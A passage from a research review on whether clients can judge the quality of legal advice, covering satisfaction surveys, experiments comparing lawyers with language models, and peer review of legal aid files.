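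The firm also helped choose whom the researchers met, because data protection law led it to send out the invitations itself. It understandably left out people who were terminally ill or had a psychiatric condition, but it was also reluctant to allow contact with some disgruntled clients. It didn't disclose how many people it had left out, so the response rate is unknown. Melville and colleagues expect that angrier clients would have had similar complaints, but that their solicitors might have been less successful at deflecting them. This is a large concession, because the study's central result is that solicitors deflected complaints successfully.

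The researchers also did not have an independent lawyer assess whether the solicitors' advice was right, or whether the 14 withdrawn claims deserved to fail. They only took information from the files. Research on legal aid work did include expert review, alongside a survey of 867 clients. Without such a review, a client whose solicitor had wrongly given up on a strong claim might well have given the same explanation as the others, a biased expert and a lack of funds. In one case, a hospital trust had taken nine months to respond to requests for records. The solicitor threatened court action, but an internal memo advised caution because the claim was not worth much. The client was in no position to judge whether that advice was sensible or neglectful.

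Some of the praise was for legal work. Several claimants who had been through long negotiations said their solicitor had told them the first offer was too low, and that they would otherwise have accepted much less. These clients could see the value of the advice because a better offer followed. But another man, whose claim took twelve and a half years, had no way to tell whether a different solicitor could have settled it in six.

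### A fair hearing and a good result

Social psychologists who study procedural justice have found that people value a fair process partly for its own sake, so clients' interest in how a lawyer treats them doesn't mean they misunderstand what matters. In 1975, John Thibaut and Laurens Walker distinguished control over a decision from control over the process leading to it, which includes the chance to take part. According to Palmer and colleagues, Thibaut and Walker found that control over the process was the key to people's satisfaction with legal procedures. Allan Lind and Tom Tyler brought the research together in a 1988 book, and Tyler later listed four things that people look for in legal proceedings: a decision-maker they can trust, respect, neutrality and a chance to have their say.

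Clients are the best judges of some of this, such as whether they felt heard. Tyler also found that people accept an unfavourable decision more readily if they think the procedure was fair. This is good when the decision is right, but a client who feels well treated has less reason to question a wrong one.

But most of this research is about courts and judges, and Melville and colleagues point out that it has not focused on clients' relationships with their own lawyers. Unlike a judge, a lawyer isn't supposed to be neutral, and clients hire one partly to win.

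Clients also care a great deal about the result. In Vanilla Research's groups, home buyers forgave a solicitor a lot of coldness and inefficiency if they got the keys on the agreed day. People who had divorced defined a good solicitor largely by the settlement. In hindsight, the outcome often decided whether clients in both groups thought the experience had been good. Hill found no significant difference in importance between the outcome and the attorney. She noted that this contradicted earlier work by Tyler and by Jonathan Casper, including a study of people facing felony charges, in which the process had mattered more. But with a sample of 126, her test could easily have missed a real difference.

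Outcomes may affect ratings of competence more than ratings of manner. In Hill's survey, satisfaction with the outcome correlated at 0.61 with satisfaction with the attorney's legal competence and at 0.47 with satisfaction with communication. Clients seem to have inferred the quality of the work from the result, as most people would when they can't assess the work directly, although the result also depends on luck and the facts of the case.

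Clients facing criminal charges often have the most to lose, and in England and Wales they are less satisfied than other clients. Today's Family Lawyer reports that in the Consumer Panel's 2026 Tracker Survey, 78% of people who had used a lawyer for an offence or criminal charge were satisfied with the service, compared with 90% of all clients. This may be because of bad outcomes or because they had less choice of lawyer. Across all types of case, only 73% of clients who felt unable to choose their lawyer were satisfied. The published figures don't separate the two explanations.

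### Reading a 90% satisfaction rate

The Tracker Survey is the largest regular source on what clients in England and Wales think. The 2026 edition covers 3,802 people who had used legal services in the previous two years. Of these, 90% were satisfied with the service, up from 79% in 2012, according to Legal Futures' *Most consumers think they should keep interest from client accounts*.

Clients were happiest with will-writing and powers of attorney, where 96% were satisfied with the service. These matters are usually uncontested, and the client gets the document they asked for. One of Vanilla Research's participants said of a will, "we don't know it's gone wrong until we're dead".

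In 2026, only 14% of dissatisfied clients complained formally to the firm, and 40% did nothing, up from 28% the year before. Legal Futures' *Consumers “generally satisfied” with legal services providers, key survey finds* reports that, in an earlier survey of 750 people for the Competition and Markets Authority, unhappy clients who didn't complain usually thought it would take too long or achieve little. A firm that relies on complaints would therefore see even less of its clients' dissatisfaction than one that runs a survey.

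The Panel itself warns against reading too much into the Tracker. When solicitors argued in 2017 that high satisfaction showed the market was working, the Panel replied that satisfaction levels do not tell the whole story, which Legal Futures used as its headline, *Satisfaction levels do not tell the whole story*. The Panel's *Work Programme 2026/27* (2026) also argues that better satisfaction figures do not amount to "genuine consumer empowerment". The Panel's main concern there is choice and information. For example, only 67% of clients who had shopped around found it easy to get information about quality. The Panel's *Consumer Impact Report* (2014) addressed competence more directly, calling it a major concern that the technical quality of legal advice "remains largely unknown".

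Scores this high also make it hard to compare lawyers. If one firm satisfies 92% of its clients and another 88%, a researcher would need replies from about 880 clients of each firm to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. Many small firms could not supply that many.

Bad advice could also be common even when the satisfaction score is high. If 20% of clients received poor advice, and the dissatisfied 10% were all among them, half of the badly advised clients would still have reported being satisfied.

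## Experiments in which lay people judge lawyers and language models

Experiments can separate the effects of a lawyer's manner and competence, which surveys like Hill's can't, because the researchers decide which lawyer is competent and which is pleasant.

### Four versions of one interview

In *Value of Interpersonal Skills in Lawyering*, Feldman and Wilson (1981) made four versions of a videotaped attorney-client interview. The attorney had either high or low legal competence, and either high or low relational skill (roughly, good or bad manner). Each of 93 people watched one version and rated the attorney on 17 measures, such as how expert and trustworthy the attorney seemed and whether the viewer would recommend the attorney to others.

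The attorney with high competence and high relational skill came first with viewers. The attorney with low competence and high relational skill came second on 16 of the 17 measures, ahead of the competent attorney with poor relational skill. These last two attorneys are essentially the kind adviser and the curt adviser from the deadline case.

Psychologists call this a 2×2 factorial design. Write LH for the average rating of the attorney with low competence and high relational skill, HL for the reverse, and HH and LL for the other two. Then:

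- effect of relational skill = ½[(HH + LH) − (HL + LL)]
- effect of competence = ½[(HH + HL) − (LH + LL)]

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves LH − HL, so if the kind, less competent attorney outranks the curt, competent one, relational skill must have had the larger effect. Feldman and Wilson concluded that relational skill contributes more than competence to a client's perception of an attorney, and for these four tapes their conclusion follows from the ranking.

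The result may not hold for other tapes, because it depends on how far apart the researchers set "high" and "low". Competence and relational skill have no common unit. If one script makes the attorney slightly vague about the law and another makes the attorney openly rude, the rudeness will probably matter more.

Of the two attorneys with good relational skill, the viewers preferred the competent one, so they must have noticed some difference in competence. But a script can show low competence through mistakes that anyone would spot, such as forgetting to ask what happened, or through mistakes that only a lawyer would spot, such as giving the wrong deadline. The second kind matters more for credence goods.

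The finding on perceived expertise is arguably the most important. Unless expertise was the single exception among the 17 measures, the viewers thought that the pleasant, less competent attorney was more expert than the competent, unpleasant one. That would support the suspicion, which Hill's survey raised but couldn't test, that a client's overall impression of a lawyer affects every rating. The result on 16 of the 17 measures would then be weaker evidence than it sounds, because the measures would mostly reflect that same impression.

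The experiment was small, with about 23 people per tape. With groups that size, a comparison of two tapes has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations, which is conventionally considered large. The viewers also only watched a single scripted interview. They had no legal problem, couldn't ask the attorney anything and had nothing to lose from bad advice. The trained standardised clients that some assessors now use at least take part in the interview. Feldman and Wilson recommended that law schools teach relational skills as well as legal competence, which seems reasonable whatever the exact size of the effect.

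Lay people responded even less to knowledge in *Differences in Expert Witness Knowledge*, which varied how much an expert witness knew and asked mock jurors to judge the testimony. Jurors did not find the more knowledgeable expert more credible, nor were they more likely to agree with the testimony. The expert's knowledge affected only likeability, with jurors preferring the less knowledgeable expert.

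### Legal advice with the author hidden

Language models make this kind of experiment easier to run, because a researcher can give a model and a lawyer the same question and hide who wrote which answer. Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2025) did so in *Objection Overruled!*, which reports three experiments with 288 people living in the UK. In an earlier survey by some of the same researchers, 45% of respondents said they would be likely to use a language model for legal advice.

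The researchers wrote 18 short legal problems, six each on traffic, planning and property law, based on real questions from a British legal advice forum on Reddit. In one, a landlord had said a dog was fine and then threatened to evict the tenant over it. Three lawyers, one for each area, wrote a short answer to each problem without seeing the answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o or knowing how the researchers would use their own. The traffic lawyer was also a co-author of the paper. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is now several generations old.

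In the first experiment, 100 people each read all 18 problems, nine with the model's answer and nine with a lawyer's. After each answer, they rated from 1 to 9 how much they agreed that they would feel confident acting on the advice. Half of them saw a label identifying each answer's author. The second experiment repeated the unlabelled version with 78 new people, and the researchers registered their plan in advance.

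| | Model's advice | Lawyers' advice | Effect size (d_z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, author hidden | 7.23 | 6.74 | 0.55 |
| Experiment 1, author shown | 7.42 | 7.30 | 0.15 (not significant) |
| Experiment 2, author hidden | 7.08 | 6.82 | 0.37 |

The effect size d_z is the average difference between a person's two ratings, divided by the standard deviation of those differences. If the differences follow a bell curve, a d_z of 0.55 means that about 71% of people gave the model's advice the higher average rating, and 0.37 means about 64%. The average differences were modest, at half a point and a quarter of a point on a nine-point scale. People were fairly willing to act on all the advice they read.

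Showing who wrote the advice seems to have helped the lawyers more than the model. People who saw the labels rated the lawyers' advice 0.56 points higher than people who didn't, and the model's advice 0.19 points higher. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that people may have felt they ought to trust a lawyer more. But the evidence that the labels changed the gap between lawyers and model is weak. The p-value was 0.04, and the Bayes factor was 1.58, so the data were only about 1.6 times as likely if the labels changed the gap as if they didn't.

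In the third experiment, 110 other people rated on a six-point scale whether a model or a lawyer had written each text. The researchers had first removed phrases like "As a lawyer" from the start of three of the model's answers. Given one text of each kind, participants would have ranked them correctly 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Participants in the first two experiments may have half-recognised the model's style and preferred it anyway, but the researchers didn't ask the same people both questions.

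### Shorter, harder to read and unchecked

The model's answers averaged 124 words and the lawyers' 170, so the preference that raters often have for longer answers can't explain this result. The model's answers were also harder to read. They scored 72 on the Lix scale, which combines sentence length with the share of long words, while the lawyers' answers scored 57. A score of 50 counts as difficult and 60 as very difficult.

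Simpler language therefore does not explain why the model did better. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that people may have taken complex language as a sign of good advice. Another possible explanation is that the model wrote more confidently. Lawyers tend to hedge and give both sides of an argument, partly because clients can sue them. In the dog case, the lawyer set out an argument that the landlord's spoken promise had changed the lease, but said it would be hard to make. The model wrote that the promise could count as a waiver if the tenant had evidence of it, and recommended the housing charity Shelter. A tenant could reasonably find the model's answer more useful.

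Nobody checked whether the advice was right. Schneiders and colleagues say this didn't matter for their purpose, which was to measure people's willingness to act on the advice, and they recommend that legal experts check it in future work. But they also discuss the danger of "overtrust" in the model, and showing that people trusted the advice too much would require knowing how good it was.

Some of the published answers suggest that it mattered. One person asks about a council that has refused permission for a metal fence. The model's advice is to comply with the council. The lawyer says that a fence usually needs no permission if it meets certain height requirements, whatever its colour or material, unless the property is listed or in a conservation area or national park. If the lawyer is right, a householder who followed the model's advice might give up the fence unnecessarily.

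In another problem, a driver has a ticket under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law", but no British statute has that name. The model's answer treated the name as real and described the offence that the section supposedly creates. The lawyer guessed that the ticket referred to section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, and said so. The model's answer reads more smoothly because it doesn't question the client. These examples show how the model's advice could be both more appealing and worse, but they don't show how often that happened.

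### Law professors also prefer the model

*Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026) found that experts also prefer language models' answers, at least for short answers to students. We would expect experts to choose differently if lay people preferred language models only because they can't judge law.

Sixteen professors from 14 American law schools, all teaching contract law from the same casebook, submitted questions that a first-year student might ask in office hours. The researchers chose 40, and each professor answered ten that they hadn't written. Two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered the same questions, and NotebookLM could consult the casebook. The professors then made 2,918 blind comparisons between pairs of answers, choosing the one they would rather give a student. They never judged their own answers.

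The professors preferred the AI answer in about 75% of comparisons with human ones. Every professor favored the AI answers overall, choosing them at least 56% of the time. The professors also flagged 3.5% of the AI answers and 12% of the human ones as low quality and harmful to student learning, with individual professors' flagging rates ranging from 1% to 40%.

The professors in this comparison were told to spend no more than three minutes writing each answer and to avoid research, whereas a lawyer advising a client would normally check the law first.

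The professors also picked the answer they preferred rather than marking answers for correctness. Stanford Law School announced the study under the headline *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*, which is a little stronger than the design supports. Salinas and colleagues deliberately asked for preferences because two opposing answers to a hard legal question can both be good. But many of the 40 questions have a right answer, such as whether a counteroffer ends the original offer. The AI advantage was about as large on questions that mostly tested recall of a case or statute (77% for Gemini) as on hypothetical problems (74%).

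To find out whether style explained the result, Salinas and colleagues measured seven features of each answer and tested how well these predicted the professors' choices. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rival had about 1.9 times the odds of being chosen, even though the researchers had told the models to match the usual length of human answers. A confident tone made no significant difference. Answers that scored as easier to read did worse, which is consistent with lay people's preference for the more complex text in the British experiments.

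The AI answers won more often than these features predicted. Salinas and colleagues conclude that the rest of the advantage plausibly comes from better content. They may be right, but the features only capture things like word counts and sentence structure. Before the comparison, the researchers standardised the formatting but left in words of encouragement and praise, because human answers often had them too. A warmer tone could account for some of the unexplained advantage.

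The judges' expertise is a better reason to think that content mattered. Contracts professors should notice most errors in first-year contract law. If they notice 95% of them, the wrong answer in the worked example wins only about 15% of comparisons. An AI that was often wrong would be unlikely to win 75% of comparisons judged by these professors, unless their own hurried answers were wrong about as often.

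Salinas and colleagues later used another language model to judge newer systems. This model agreed with the professors' majority choices about as often as the most typical professor did. All of the newer systems beat the professors on average, and Claude Opus 4.7 came first.

### When evaluators score accuracy

Scoring accuracy separately from presentation is more informative than asking which answer people prefer. *VLAIR* (2025), by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI products, compared four AI products with lawyers on 200 US legal research questions. Law firms supplied the questions and reference answers. Other lawyers from a US firm had two weeks to respond and could use any research tool except generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians then scored each response without knowing who had written it.

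Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources for 40%, and clarity and presentation for 10%. The four AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. All four products also beat the lawyers on accuracy alone, scoring 78–81% on the questions they answered. ChatGPT was about as accurate as the three specialist legal products, but its sources were weaker.

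"Accurate" here partly means "complete", because an answer lost marks for leaving out anything in the reference answer. Vals AI thinks this lowered the lawyers' scores, because they wrote more briefly. When asked whether the Federal Trade Commission has jurisdiction over nonprofits, the lawyers gave a short answer without explaining the exceptions and scored 18%, while the AI products scored 80–100%. Those exceptions could be what a client running a trade association most needs to know, so the penalty seems fair in that case. The lawyers gave fewer answers that scored zero.

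The lawyers recognised that another question, about a "sponsor" selling through an unlicensed broker, concerned securities, and they scored 100%. The AI products scored between 3% and 80%, because they treated it as a question about property or missed the right provision. A client would find such an error hard to catch, since the answer could accurately describe the law on the wrong subject.

Some caution is warranted because Vals AI has at least one of the tested companies as a customer and allowed companies to withdraw before publication. Some of its figures are also hard to reconcile. It reports that AI beat the lawyers on 75% of the questions, by an average of 31 points, and that the lawyers' average margin was 9 points where they did better. Together these would imply an overall gap of about 21 points, but the headline scores differ by only 5 to 9 points, so Vals AI must have calculated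 the margins in some other way.

In a smaller Indian experiment, ratings depended heavily on the task. Hemrajani (2025), in *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India*, recruited 50 advanced law students to rate work by five language models and a lawyer with one year's experience. The case concerned a customer who found an insect in her drink at a restaurant. The students didn't know that a human had written any of the work, and they scored each piece from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, accuracy and comprehensiveness.

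One task was to write an email advising the customer what to do. GPT-4 got the highest scores on all three criteria, and the lawyer scored below every model. The students called GPT-4's email "well-structured" and "empathetic", and more of them believed a human wrote it than believed a human wrote the lawyer's. They also praised the lawyer's empathy and found it more genuine, but they wanted more detail. So empathy alone can't explain the lawyer's lower scores. The prompt had also asked for empathetic paragraphs, so the empathy in the models' emails was partly a result of the instructions.

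Another task was to find at least five relevant Indian cases. This time the lawyer came first on all three criteria, although the students thought some of the models' research was well organised. A manual check showed that every case the models supplied was either invented or didn't apply. The students noticed some of this, and one reported being unable to find a case that GPT-4 had cited.

The same raters therefore preferred a model on one task and the lawyer on another, where an error was easy to check. The simple model of ratings predicts this reversal when the detection rate rises. This evidence is only suggestive, because the tasks also differed in other ways and nobody independently checked the emails. Hemrajani compared models from April 2024 with a single junior lawyer. The products that Vals AI tested in July 2025 were far better at legal research, though that test covered American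 law.

### Separating manner from correctness

A preference for a model's advice doesn't by itself show whether people preferred its manner or its legal content. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the AI's 75% win rate among the professors corresponds to an advantage of about 1.1 units. That advantage could come entirely from better manner, entirely from better legal content, or from a combination, for example 2.1 units of better legal content minus 1 unit of worse manner.

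The lay people in the British experiments may have liked the model's confidence, or they may have recognised that its advice was more practical. The results from professors and from Vals AI make the second explanation more credible, but they concern newer models, American law and different questions. GPT-4o's advice on English planning law in 2024 could easily have been more popular than a lawyer's but less accurate.

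Applying Feldman and Wilson's design to a model's answers would settle the matter. For each legal question, researchers would prepare four answers: warm and correct, warm and wrong, curt and correct, and curt and wrong. None of the language model studies above did this. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) examines a related problem by auditing chatbots' answers on Indian contract law and surveying law students. But an audit and a survey can't show how the same students would react to the same error in a warmer or colder answer. Some experiments on general preference data come closer to Feldman and Wilson's design, but they don't involve legal advice.

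The worked example gives an idea of what such an experiment might find. As before, warmth is worth 1 unit and an error costs 3 units with raters who notice it. These are the shares of raters who would choose the first answer in each pair:

| Pair of answers | 20% notice the error | 80% notice the error |
|---|---|---|
| Warm and correct, or curt and correct | 73% | 73% |
| Warm and correct, or warm and wrong | 59% | 86% |
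| Warm and wrong, or curt and correct | 61% | 24% |
| Warm and correct, or curt and wrong | 78% | 93% |

The first row measures the value of warmth alone, and the second measures how well raters detect errors when manner is equal. The third is the deadline case. The last row shows why a simple contest between a model and a lawyer is hard to interpret. If the model is both warmer and more accurate, it wins easily whether or not most raters can judge the law.

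The design can also show whether warmth hides errors. Researchers would compare the result in the second row with the result of the same test using two curt answers. If the correct answer wins by less when both answers are warm, warmth is probably making the error harder to notice. Comparing a model with a lawyer can't show this, however many people take part.

The experiment would need dozens of questions, not one script, and errors of several kinds, from a wrong deadline to a low settlement figure. The warm and curt versions should contain the same legal points and be about the same length, since Salinas and colleagues found that length predicted the professors' choices better than any other feature they measured. (Keeping them equal is harder than it sounds, because "you should probably check this with Acas" is both a softer tone and different advice.)

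Lawyers who don't know the purpose of the experiment should confirm which answers are correct. More than one should check each answer, because experts disagree. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, describes 17 American law professors who marked the same essays without a scoring guide. Agreement between one professor's grades and the others' was only 0.58, where 1 is perfect. Questions with a definite answer, like a filing date, would reduce this disagreement.

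Using a language model for the check would be cheaper but riskier. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o gave other models' answers to a Polish legal exam far higher marks than the human examiners did, even though it had the criteria and the correct analysis. Its marks were especially high for the use of legal provisions and the flow of the argument. A judge that rewards presentation can't provide the measure of correctness that the experiment needs. Newer models may do better, but researchers would first have to compare their marks with those of human examiners.

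Lay raters and lawyers should both judge the answers, then say whether they noticed anything wrong and where. That would give a detection rate for each group and show when raters object to correct answers. The number of raters needed is manageable. If raters really prefer the warm, wrong answer 61% of the time, about 160 independent comparisons would give an 80% chance of distinguishing that from an even split. Judgments by the same person or about the same question are not fully independent, so the real number would be higher.

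The raters should also have something to lose. Feldman and Wilson's viewers and the British participants would have lost nothing by following bad advice. Someone whose job depends on a deadline might read the advice more carefully, or might be too upset to read it carefully. Researchers can't put people's jobs at risk, but they could give participants time to check the advice and pay a bonus to those who act on correct advice. Some participants would presumably open Acas's page, and researchers could count how many read far enough to find the old time limit.

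## Client ratings compared with expert review of legal work

Most researchers who survey legal clients don't check the lawyers' work, and Schneiders and colleagues didn't check the advice their participants preferred. A few British researchers have both asked clients about a service and had experienced lawyers assess it. Their largest project was on legal aid, the public scheme that pays for legal help for people who can't afford it.

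### The legal aid contracting study

Between 1997 and 1999, the agency that ran legal aid in England and Wales tried out new contracts for advice on civil problems such as debt, welfare benefits, housing and employment. Moorhead, Sherr and Paterson (2003), in *Contesting Professionalism*, used the trial to compare 43 non-profit advice agencies, whose advisers were almost all nonlawyers, with 100 other organisations, nearly all of them solicitors' firms. They had four sources of evidence:

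- advisers' records of how 82,705 cases ended
- 867 usable replies to a postal survey of 3,052 clients, a response rate of 28%
- peer reviewers' marks for 718 closed files
- 45 planned visits by model clients, who were actors and market researchers posing as real clients

The Legal Aid Agency, which runs the scheme today, still considers peer review the best available way to measure the quality of advice. For the trial, Moorhead and colleagues picked seven reviewers from 170 applicants. All seven were solicitors who had worked in both private firms and non-profit agencies. They marked each file from 1 (nonperformance) to 5 (excellence), with 3 meaning "threshold competence", the level every organisation should have been reaching. A second reviewer marked about a quarter of the files again to check consistency.

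Reviewers assessed whether the advice was legally correct, appropriate, comprehensive and timely. They also assessed the adviser's communication and client handling, as far as the file showed these, so the overall mark doesn't measure technical quality alone. The researchers asked clients only about things they thought clients could judge, such as whether the adviser listened and had enough time for them, and not about whether the advice was right.

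| | Solicitors | Nonlawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Clients: excellent or very good | 70% | 76% |
| Clients: fair | 16% | 16% |
| Clients: poor or very poor | 13% | 8% |
| Reviewers: above threshold | 24% | 41% |
| Reviewers: at threshold | 52% | 34% |
| Reviewers: below threshold | 25% | 25% |

Seventy percent of solicitors' clients thought the service was excellent or very good, while reviewers put about a quarter of solicitors' files below threshold competence and only about a quarter above it. These figures don't prove that many clients were happy with bad work, because the badly served quarter could all have been among the 30% who gave lower ratings.

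The two scales also mean different things. Clients rated 44% of solicitors' cases "excellent", and reviewers gave that mark to 3% of solicitors' files. A client who calls a service excellent probably means it went very well for them, while the reviewer is comparing the file with the best work they know of.

The low ratings are more informative. Only 13% of solicitors' clients called the service poor or very poor, but 25% of the solicitors' files were below threshold. If the clients who replied were typical of those whose files the reviewers read, then roughly half of the solicitors' badly served clients (12 in 25) rated the service as fair or better, even if every unhappy client had a substandard file. For nonlawyers' clients, the share was at least two-thirds (17 in 25). The real shares are probably higher, since some of the unhappy clients must have had good files.

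That supposition is weak because the reviewers visited mainly larger organisations in cities, and nearly three-quarters of the clients didn't return the questionnaire. According to Sherr, in *Bringing the Good News from Ghent to Aix*, the clients who replied did not differ in any major way from those who didn't. But the researchers could only compare what they already knew about both groups, which wouldn't have included how satisfied the non-repliers were.

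### Where ratings and reviews agreed

The same study also gives good evidence for client ratings. Nonlawyers did better than solicitors on client satisfaction, reviewers' assessments and case outcomes, so anyone choosing between the two groups by satisfaction scores would have chosen correctly.

The difference in satisfaction was small, though. After Moorhead and colleagues adjusted for factors such as the type of case, the client's age and whether the client had won any money, the p-value was 0.064. If the two groups of clients were equally satisfied, a gap at least this big would turn up about 6% of the time, just over the conventional limit of 5%.

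The gap in outcomes was clearer. Solicitors were about a quarter as likely as nonlawyers to get a financial gain for a client in a welfare benefits case, and about half as likely in an employment case. Results in housing cases were more mixed. Most clients in both groups got advice but no concrete result, so these comparisons are based on a minority of cases.

Reviewers rated 41% of nonlawyers' files above threshold, compared with 24% of solicitors'. The reviewers knew whose files they were reading, because removing every identifying detail was impractical. But they were solicitors, so bias towards their own profession would not explain the nonlawyers' higher ratings.

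After adjusting for factors such as hours spent and type of case, Moorhead and colleagues also report that solicitors' files had about five to six times the odds of falling below threshold. This finding deserves more caution because the two groups had the same share of files below threshold before the adjustment, so the whole difference comes from the statistical model.

Clients and reviewers may have agreed about the two groups because the same thing improved both the advisers' manner and their legal work. Extra time lets an adviser both listen and check the law, and nonlawyers usually spent at least two and a half hours longer on comparable cases, which roughly doubled the cost. But nonlawyers still did better when the researchers held hours constant. Moorhead and colleagues put more weight on specialisation. Debt and benefits were the agencies' main business, but badly paid side work for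 many solicitors.

Clients may have noticed some of that expertise. The two groups' questionnaire answers differed most on whether the adviser knew the right people to speak to, with 77% of nonlawyers' clients giving the top answer, compared with 61% of solicitors' clients. This was probably the closest question to a measure of competence.

In the model-client visits, by contrast, reviewers had more concerns about advice from nonlawyer agencies than about advice from solicitors. The difference wasn't statistically significant, with only 12 agencies and 33 firms visited. Agencies may have done worse because volunteers often handled the first interview and paid specialists took over later.

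In the same trial, the researchers randomly assigned solicitors' firms to one of three payment methods, and the firms paid a fixed sum for a minimum number of cases did the worst work. Moorhead and colleagues warn that, because clients can't assess quality, price competition would lead firms to cut quality in favour of things clients can see. Holmstrom and Milgrom make a similar prediction about paying for the measurable part of a job.

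When hours and other factors were held constant, however, the fixed-price firms had the lowest odds of a substandard file among the three groups of solicitors. But these firms may have lowered quality by cutting hours, and adjusting for hours would hide that effect.

### Group averages and single cases

Satisfaction scores can rank two groups of advisers correctly even if no client can tell good advice from bad. If clients with strong and weak files are equally likely to be pleased within each group, then 76% of nonlawyers' clients and 70% of solicitors' clients are pleased whatever the quality of their files. The averages still rank the groups correctly, perhaps because nonlawyers are both friendlier and more specialised.

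To see how little the averages reveal, let S be 1 if a client rates the service excellent or very good and 0 otherwise, and let Q be 1 if a reviewer puts the file above threshold and 0 otherwise. The overall covariance between S and Q, which measures how far they go together, is the sum of two parts:

Cov(S, Q) = (average covariance within groups) + (covariance between group averages)

For two groups of equal size, the second part is the product of the two gaps divided by four. The gaps are 0.06 in satisfaction and 0.17 in quality, so this part is 0.06 × 0.17 / 4 ≈ 0.0026. Dividing by the standard deviations of S and Q, about 0.44 and 0.47, gives a correlation of about 0.01. This would be the whole correlation if clients couldn't judge their own cases at all. About 74% of clients with above-threshold files would then be pleased, compared with 73% of everyone else.

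Only the part within groups depends on whether clients can judge their own cases, and the group averages barely restrict it. With these percentages, the correlation between a client's rating and the quality of their file could be anywhere from about −0.73 to +0.42. Inferring a correlation across individuals from one across group averages is known as the ecological fallacy.

Finding the true correlation between client ratings and expert reviews requires both for the same cases, so researchers have to plan for this overlap. Two random samples of 867 and 718 from 82,705 cases would share only about eight cases. In *Contesting Professionalism*, Moorhead and colleagues do not report a correlation between a client's rating and the reviewer's mark for that client's file. A companion article, *What clients know* (2003), is about client perspectives and legal competence.

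The same distinction applies to language models. A developer who asks users which of two models they prefer overall needs only the averages to come out in the right order, and these legal aid clients' ratings could have been accurate enough for that. A reward signal is harder to get right because it has to rank individual answers to the same question.

### Two verdicts on the same visit

Studies that use model clients come closer to a case-by-case comparison, because a lay person and a lawyer can both judge the same interview. After each visit in the contracting study, the model client wrote down what the adviser had said and how the visit had gone, and a reviewer assessed the advice from those notes.

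Sherr describes a model client's visit to an adviser about a problem at work. She found him "very helpful, reassuring and personal" and was impressed by his concern for her job. He told her that unfair bosses often take advantage of part-time women workers because they know how much these women need their jobs. The reviewer agreed that he was empathetic but thought he didn't know enough law to be spending legal aid money, and called the visit "a good example of touchy feely advice". He is much like the kind adviser in the deadline case, though he did suggest several other places she could try, including Acas and a trade union.

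For a later, larger study, *An Anatomy of Access*, Moorhead and Sherr (2002) arranged 294 visits, in person or by phone, to solicitors and non-profit agencies in England and Wales. The model clients asked about debt, housing or a child's special educational needs, and always chose a provider without a specialist contract in that subject. The main aim was to see whether providers would refer them to somebody better qualified.

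In about 12% of visits, the advice was so poor that the adviser probably should have sent the client elsewhere, and in about 7% it looked damaging to the client's interests. These shares are low only because most model clients received no advice at all. Specialist lawyers reviewed all 50 visits in which the adviser gave advice and didn't suggest going anywhere else. They judged the advice inadequate or poor in 70% of these visits and the suggested plan of action damaging in 40%.

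Model clients were much more positive. They found the adviser very or fairly helpful in 88% of the 95 visits that led to an interview, and in 74% they felt they had received clear advice on how to proceed.

The 50 reviewed visits are among those 95, so we can work out the minimum number of times the two verdicts conflicted. Model clients called the adviser unhelpful in 11 interviews, while reviewers found inadequate or poor advice in 35. Even if all 11 were among those 35, the model clients must have found the adviser helpful in the other 24. By the same reasoning, they thought the advice was clear in at least 10 of the 35, though clear advice can still be wrong.

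Moorhead and Sherr may overstate slightly when they conclude that most of their model clients felt they had received adequate advice when they hadn't. Only 23% of those who had an interview thought the adviser had dealt with the whole problem, and most of the rest said the adviser had dealt with some of it. These clients had noticed that something was missing, even if they liked the adviser.

The individual reports suggest that lay people are better at noticing missing advice than wrong advice. In one education visit, the model client asked three times what her rights were, but the pleasant adviser kept telling her to talk to the school, and she left feeling powerless. The reviewer called the advice "hopeless", and the client could also see that it had failed, because noticing an unanswered question takes no legal knowledge.

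After another visit, the model client wrote that she had been "treated with respect, empathy and professionalism". The reviewer said that the adviser "knew some law but gave the wrong advice". The reviewer thought this was possibly more damaging than ignorance, because a client who has seen an adviser who seems knowledgeable probably won't seek advice elsewhere.

The housing visits show that wrong advice can reassure a client. The model client posed as a single parent whose landlord wanted her out because she was three months behind with her rent. She had fallen behind because the council had not decided her claim for housing benefit. One adviser told her that a judge would be sympathetic, and another that a court wouldn't let the landlord repossess the flat, since the delay was the council's. But under the law at the time, a judge had to order possession if the landlord had served proper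 notice on a tenant more than two months in arrears. The reviewer feared that a real client would feel safe and do nothing.

She would also have been unable to notice some omissions. Nearly every adviser said that the landlord needed a court order, but only about one in eight mentioned the consequences of leaving voluntarily. Doing so could have made her "intentionally homeless" and weakened her claim to help from the council. A tenant who had never heard of that rule would have had no reason to ask about it.

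Lay people sometimes judged the advice more harshly than the expert reviewers did. On another education call, the adviser read information from a file in a slow and disjointed way. The model client found it confusing, while the reviewer was broadly satisfied, despite a mistake about a time limit. Moorhead and Sherr treat this as a case where service mattered more to the client than technical quality. It could also be a failure of the advice itself, since a parent who can't follow it may not be able to use it.

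These results don't show how often legal advice in general is wrong, because the advisers were all working outside their specialist contracts. The reviewers were specialists and may have held generalists to a high standard, although they tended to excuse partial advice if the adviser had invited the client back. They also relied on the model clients' notes, so an adviser could lose marks if the model client forgot to write down a correct point. The model clients had trained for the job and weren't facing eviction, so a frightened tenant might be more easily reassured than they were.

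### Satisfied buyers and failed wills

Researchers have also collected both client ratings and expert reviews of wills, where mistakes usually come to light only after the buyer has died. In 2011 four public bodies, including the regulator of solicitors, published IFF Research's *Understanding the consumer experience of will-writing services*. Real customers obtained 102 wills, either by buying them from solicitors, will-writing companies and other providers or by completing them themselves from a pack or website. Assessors then graded 101 of the wills without knowing who had written them.

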